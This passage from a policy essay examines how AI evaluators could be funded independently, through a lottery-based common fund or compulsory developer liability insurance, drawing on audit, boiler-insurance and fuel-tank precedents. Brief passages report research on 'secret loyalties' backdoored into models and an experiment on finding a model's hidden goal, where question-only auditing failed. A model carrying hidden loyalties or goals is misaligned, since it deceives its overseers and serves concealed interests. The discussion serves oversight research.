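The fund might spend $50 million on year-round audits of the five companies and $75 million on 50 tests of particular models, at $1.5 million each. Repeating ten of those tests (one in five, as in Gujarat) would cost $15 million. That would leave $40 million for developing better tests and training new evaluators, and $20 million in reserve. The fund would send the money wherever the danger seemed greatest. If Finchley built an unusually risky model, it might receive $30 million of testing while paying only $10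 million.

When Northgate finishes a new model, the fund decides which kinds of expertise the test needs and holds a draw for each. Seven firms on its list are qualified to test for hacking ability. Two of them sell other services to Northgate and one has no free staff, so the fund draws from the other four, including Alder. Alder has a 25 per cent chance of getting the job whether it called Northgate's last model "limited" or "serious".

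That removes Alder's fear of losing Northgate as a client, but Alder could come to fear losing the fund's work instead. Suppose most of Alder's work now comes from the fund, and Alder expects $4 million in future profit from staying on the list. If Northgate could respond to a harsh report by complaining about Alder's methods, and the complaint raised Alder's chance of removal by only five percentage points, honesty would cost Alder $200,000 on average. The fund would therefore need to publish its grounds for removing a firm and let firms appeal to people who don't answer to the developers.

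### Objections to a common fund

Northgate would supply 40 per cent of the money in this example and might expect a matching say. If votes followed payments, Northgate and Eastmere would together control the fund. Giving each developer one vote wouldn't solve the problem, since all five might prefer gentle tests. A better rule would separate payment from control completely. Developers could advise the fund on technical matters, but people without a financial stake in AI companies would hold a majority on its board, much as investors would have on Franken's.

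A voluntary fund would find it harder to resist its largest contributor, because Northgate could threaten to withdraw its $80 million. A compulsory levy, like the one that supports the accounting oversight board, removes that threat. Developers could still lobby politicians to cut the levy or appoint friendlier managers. That is a weakness, but lobbying a legislature is slower and more visible than not renewing a contract.

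Giving the choice to a government raises a different worry, because governments buy AI systems, want their own companies to win and may want models that suit the people in power. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, focus on "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person or group. Existing American government testers belong to the executive branch, which would have little reason to look for models secretly loyal to it. The executive branch also has power over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and other departments control export licences and antitrust cases.

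Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team to test the models that government uses. This would help when Congress and the president disagree, but less when the same party controls both. Choosing evaluators by lottery also offers some protection, because officials can't pick a loyal one. They could still try to control which firms enter the lottery, so it would be safer to require more than one branch of government to approve the firms. Independent researchers with their own money could also test publicly available models without anyone's permission.

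Random assignment could also send evaluators who lack the right expertise. Gujarat's auditors all took similar samples with standard equipment, but AI evaluation can cover subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, according to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology reported by Jefferson Public Radio. A biologist who tested a model's hacking skills might miss the danger. Drawing evaluators separately for each speciality would solve most of this problem, and longer assignments would help with the rest. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, and two or three years might suit embedded evaluators. A fixed term that the developer can't end or extend would give the evaluator time to learn without the usual hope of renewal.

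The shortage of competent evaluators is harder to overcome. A lottery among four firms leaves some uncertainty about who will get the job, but there is none if only one firm is qualified. More money wouldn't fix this immediately. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year including computing and overheads, $200 million would pay for 400 of them, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes now employ only a few hundred. A new fund that tried to spend everything in its first year would mostly bid up salaries.

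Steady pay should attract more people over time. In Gujarat, the assigned work paid more than the market rate, and in both years more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. But many of those auditors already held licences, and training a frontier AI specialist takes more than a few months. The fund could start with the five largest companies' riskiest models and expand as new firms qualify. Meanwhile, it could use government testers for specialities where only one private firm is competent.

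Even a well-run fund with excellent evaluators would depend on how much access developers gave them. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. A team that could only ask the model questions failed. If Northgate only let an assigned evaluator chat with its model, it would make little difference who paid the evaluator.

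Developers may voluntarily give evaluators better access, as Anthropic has for METR, but they can also withdraw it. The FDA has less of this problem because a company that withholds required data can't legally sell its drug. The law that created an AI levy could give evaluators a similar right to examine weights and training data and to speak to staff. It could forbid the release of a model until the assigned evaluator confirms that the developer has provided this access, and let developers take security objections to an outside referee.

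## Making insurers bear the loss

A common fund can stop an evaluator from depending on one developer, but the evaluator still pays nothing if a model it called safe turns out to be dangerous. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the risk to be judged by someone who would have to pay for a mistake. In the LawAI essay that criticises IVOs, he proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, which compensates people whom a developer is legally responsible for harming. An insurer that underestimated the danger would charge too little and then have to pay the claims.

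### Weil's argument

Weil starts with Underwriters Laboratories, a product tester that supporters of IVOs often cite. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure. But an AI model can harm people who never bought or used it, so customers put less pressure on developers to hire a strict tester.

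Under his plan, the government would set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Insurers would use their own specialists or outside evaluators to assess each developer, set a premium and write safety conditions into the policy. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they were unsure about a model, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine.

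The testing firm Alder would then work for the insurer instead of the developer Northgate. An insurer with its own money at stake has little reason to hire a tester that writes "limited" to please Northgate. Northgate would still choose its insurer and control access to its models, but an insurer can refuse to cover models it can't inspect.

Weil says the government wouldn't need expertise in AI, which seems too optimistic. Officials can't set a sensible minimum without some idea of how much damage a model could do. They also can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how often it will have to pay.

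Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a similar change for company accounts in 2002, after Enron collapsed. A company would buy insurance against investors' losses from false accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. Shareholders would vote on how much cover to buy. The company would publish the amount and the premium, so investors could treat a high premium as a warning. Ronen made the scheme voluntary because he expected companies with honest accounts to buy cover to prove their honesty. No major stock market has adopted it, so there is no evidence of how well it works in practice.

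### A billion-dollar policy

Suppose Northgate buys a $1 billion policy and each year either makes no claim or claims the full amount. The insurer estimates the chance of a claim at 1 per cent a year. The expected annual claim is $10 million, and the insurer charges a premium of $12 million. It then pays Alder $1 million to inspect Northgate. Alder finds weaknesses, and the insurer raises its estimate to 2 per cent. That doubles the expected claim to $20 million, so at the old premium the insurer would lose an average of $8 million a year, even before paying Alder.

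The insurer could raise the premium to $22 million, refuse to renew the policy, or insist on repairs. If repairs costing $5 million a year brought the chance back to 1 per cent, they would save Northgate $10 million in premiums. The insurer wouldn't want Alder to exaggerate the danger either, because a rival with a more accurate estimate could then offer Northgate a lower price.

Competition for premiums can still push the estimate down. Suppose the true chance is 2 per cent and three insurers make honest estimates around it, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of the three will average about 1.6 per cent, and the insurer that made it will probably offer the cheapest policy. Skreta and Veldkamp found the same bias when issuers shop for credit ratings. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer loses money when its estimate is too low, so an experienced one would add a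 margin to allow for the bias.

But the insurer may go a long time without having to pay a claim. If the chance of a claim is 2 per cent a year, Northgate has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A manager with a yearly bonus could keep charging $12 million and look successful throughout.

An insurer with little capital also has less reason to be careful. If it had only $300 million, its owners couldn't lose more than that. A 2 per cent chance of a full loss would then cost them an average of $6 million a year, half the premium. Weil's plan therefore depends on strict checks of insurers' finances. Insurers also pass risk to reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. If Northgate's insurer kept only a tenth of the risk, Alder's discovery would change its expected loss by $1 million, no more than the inspection cost, so the reinsurer would need to insist on the inspection.

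Cyber insurance shows that these worries are realistic. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. They had found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he finished the research before joining it.

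### Boiler insurers and the origin of TÜV

Steam boilers were the first frontier technology on which insurers tried this. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded boiler explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s and 486 in the 1850s. Factory owners around Manchester founded an inspection association in 1855, partly to keep government inspectors away. Members paid thirty shillings a year for each boiler. The association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up, and some owners didn't join because it offered no insurance.

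A company that combined boiler insurance with inspection opened in Manchester in 1859. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it began guaranteeing the boilers it inspected. However, many owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't bother to inspect. Bartrip's account therefore supports requiring a high minimum of coverage, since insurers seem to take more care when they could lose more.

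The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in the United States in 1866. Its standards became the usual specifications for designing and maintaining boilers, according to *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB*, a page from its current owner, Munich Re. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper with figures from 1915, reports that inspection reduced losses relative to premiums and warns that insurers who spent too little on inspection risked much larger claims. This is the industry's own view, but it fits the incentives in the Northgate example.

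Germany's TÜV began with both inspection and insurance. In 1865, a brewery boiler with an unnoticed crack exploded in Mannheim. Baden, unlike Prussia, had no official inspections. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, the association's 22 founders included insurance in its name and articles. Few other boiler owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to join. The association then hired its first engineer, Carl Isambert, who found wedged safety valves and other dangerous defects. A year later, he reported that no boiler he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

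TÜV is a weaker precedent for Weil's plan than the Hartford company because it became known for its inspections rather than its insurance. Its modern successors sell inspections to the companies they check. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* reports that a mining dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019, soon after TÜV Süd had inspected it, and killed hundreds of people.

### Whether insurers reduced accidents

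Expert inspection probably made boilers safer. TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* claims that the Manchester association reduced accidents to a tenth of the level under Prussia's state inspectors. But careful owners were probably more likely to join, and the association achieved some of its success before it offered any guarantee, so the comparison can't show what insurance added.

The best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks in Michigan. A state programme had paid to clean up leaks without charging owners of risky tanks more. When private insurers took over, they gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and savings of more than $400 million.

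The study compares insurance priced by risk with public cover that wasn't priced that way, so it doesn't show that insurance is safer than no insurance. The risk from fuel tanks is also easy to price, because there are thousands of similar tanks and they leak often.

Weil cites car insurance as another model, because insurers fund the crash-test institute that rates cars. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance increased traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Economists call this moral hazard. Weil would limit it by making developers pay part of each loss themselves.

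Trout also credits insurers' engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers responsible for injuries. Machines and working practices changed a great deal in those years, so the insurers' share of the improvement is hard to determine.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. More than 60 have filed to exclude AI from standard business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. By April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the company that drafts standard American policies confirmed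 it was preparing exclusions for AI agents.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, whereas Weil's law would apply to developers, who also have trouble finding cover. CSIS cites a report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Specialist insurers offer policies of $25 million to $50 million, so a developer would need at least 20 such policies to reach $1 billion of cover.

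Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, hopes that the threat of losing cover will push companies towards better safety standards. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a specialist market for AI risks to grow, as one did for cyber risks over about 20 years.

Weil argues that if a developer can't afford its premium, the system is working, because the activity does society more harm than good. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse coverage because they don't know what to charge, a compulsory minimum level of insurance would stop careful and reckless developers alike.

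Developers might respond by setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Northgate would then own the insurer that judged its models, and its own shareholders would bear the loss if the judgment was wrong. The law would have to reject captives or make outside reinsurers carry most of the risk.

Insurers lack a loss history for AI, but Weil points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before any had failed. Trout adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. This is encouraging, but AI losses could be harder to predict because a developer may replace its model within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades. Alder's six successes in 40 attempts also indicate what Northgate's model can do but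 not how often anyone will use it for an attack, which an insurer would need to estimate.

### Losses too large or too hard to trace

Northgate's insurer would pay at most $1 billion, whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would have no financial reason to demand a safeguard that reduced the larger disaster to the smaller one. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. He also expects the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as stronger containment of AI agents, to make catastrophes less likely. That is probably true of containment, but less so of tests for whether a model is deceiving its developers.

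Insurers also rely on most policyholders not claiming at the same time. A fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day.

Liability insurance pays only when the law holds the developer responsible. Investigators may never learn that a ransomware gang used Northgate's model, and even if they do, a court may blame only the gang. Contracts can also limit what a developer owes. OpenAI's standard terms generally cap its liability to a business customer at that customer's fees for the previous 12 months.

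The insurer has a conflict of interest because it wants to know the truth about a risk but saves money if a victim can't prove negligence. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. He recommends disclosure rules and, for some catastrophes, liability without proof of fault.

### Backing above the cap

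The usual way to cover very large losses is to add layers above the private policy. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys private cover, and all of them contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that cover. An industry report cited by CSIS outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and government cover above that.

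If the five developers in the earlier levy example shared a $20 billion pool in the same proportions, a disaster at Northgate could cost Eastmere $5 billion. Eastmere would therefore want strict checks on Northgate. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers facing such a bill might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as many of the largest American law firms have. But the members of a mutual might agree to check one another less strictly.

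Free government backing would weaken these incentives, as Michigan's experience with fuel tanks suggests. The industry report warns similarly about the federal programme that has backed terrorism insurance since 2002, with a limit of $100 billion a year. The government could charge developers according to their risk, but it would then need its own expert evaluators.

Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put money into a separate account and receive regular payments from the developer. If a disaster defined in the bond happens, the money goes towards the losses. Because the money is already in the account, there is no risk that an insurer will fail to pay. However, investors are unlikely to put up trillions.

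Compulsory insurance would suit some harms much better than others:

| Harm | What a compulsory policy would probably pay |
|---|---|
| False statements about a person, or a leak of private data | The claim, if the developer is liable |
| A developer's own AI agents break into another company | The claim, since investigators can often trace the agents |
| Criminals use a model in a cyberattack | Nothing, unless a court holds the developer responsible |
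| A catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Only the first part, up to the policy limit |
| Slow damage to public trust or elections | Nothing, because no court could measure each developer's share |
| A disaster that destroys courts and insurers | Nothing |

Weil wants public oversight to continue for risks that premiums don't reflect. The evaluators who study those risks would still need money from a levy, taxpayers or charities, because an insurer gains little by paying to test for losses it will never have to cover.
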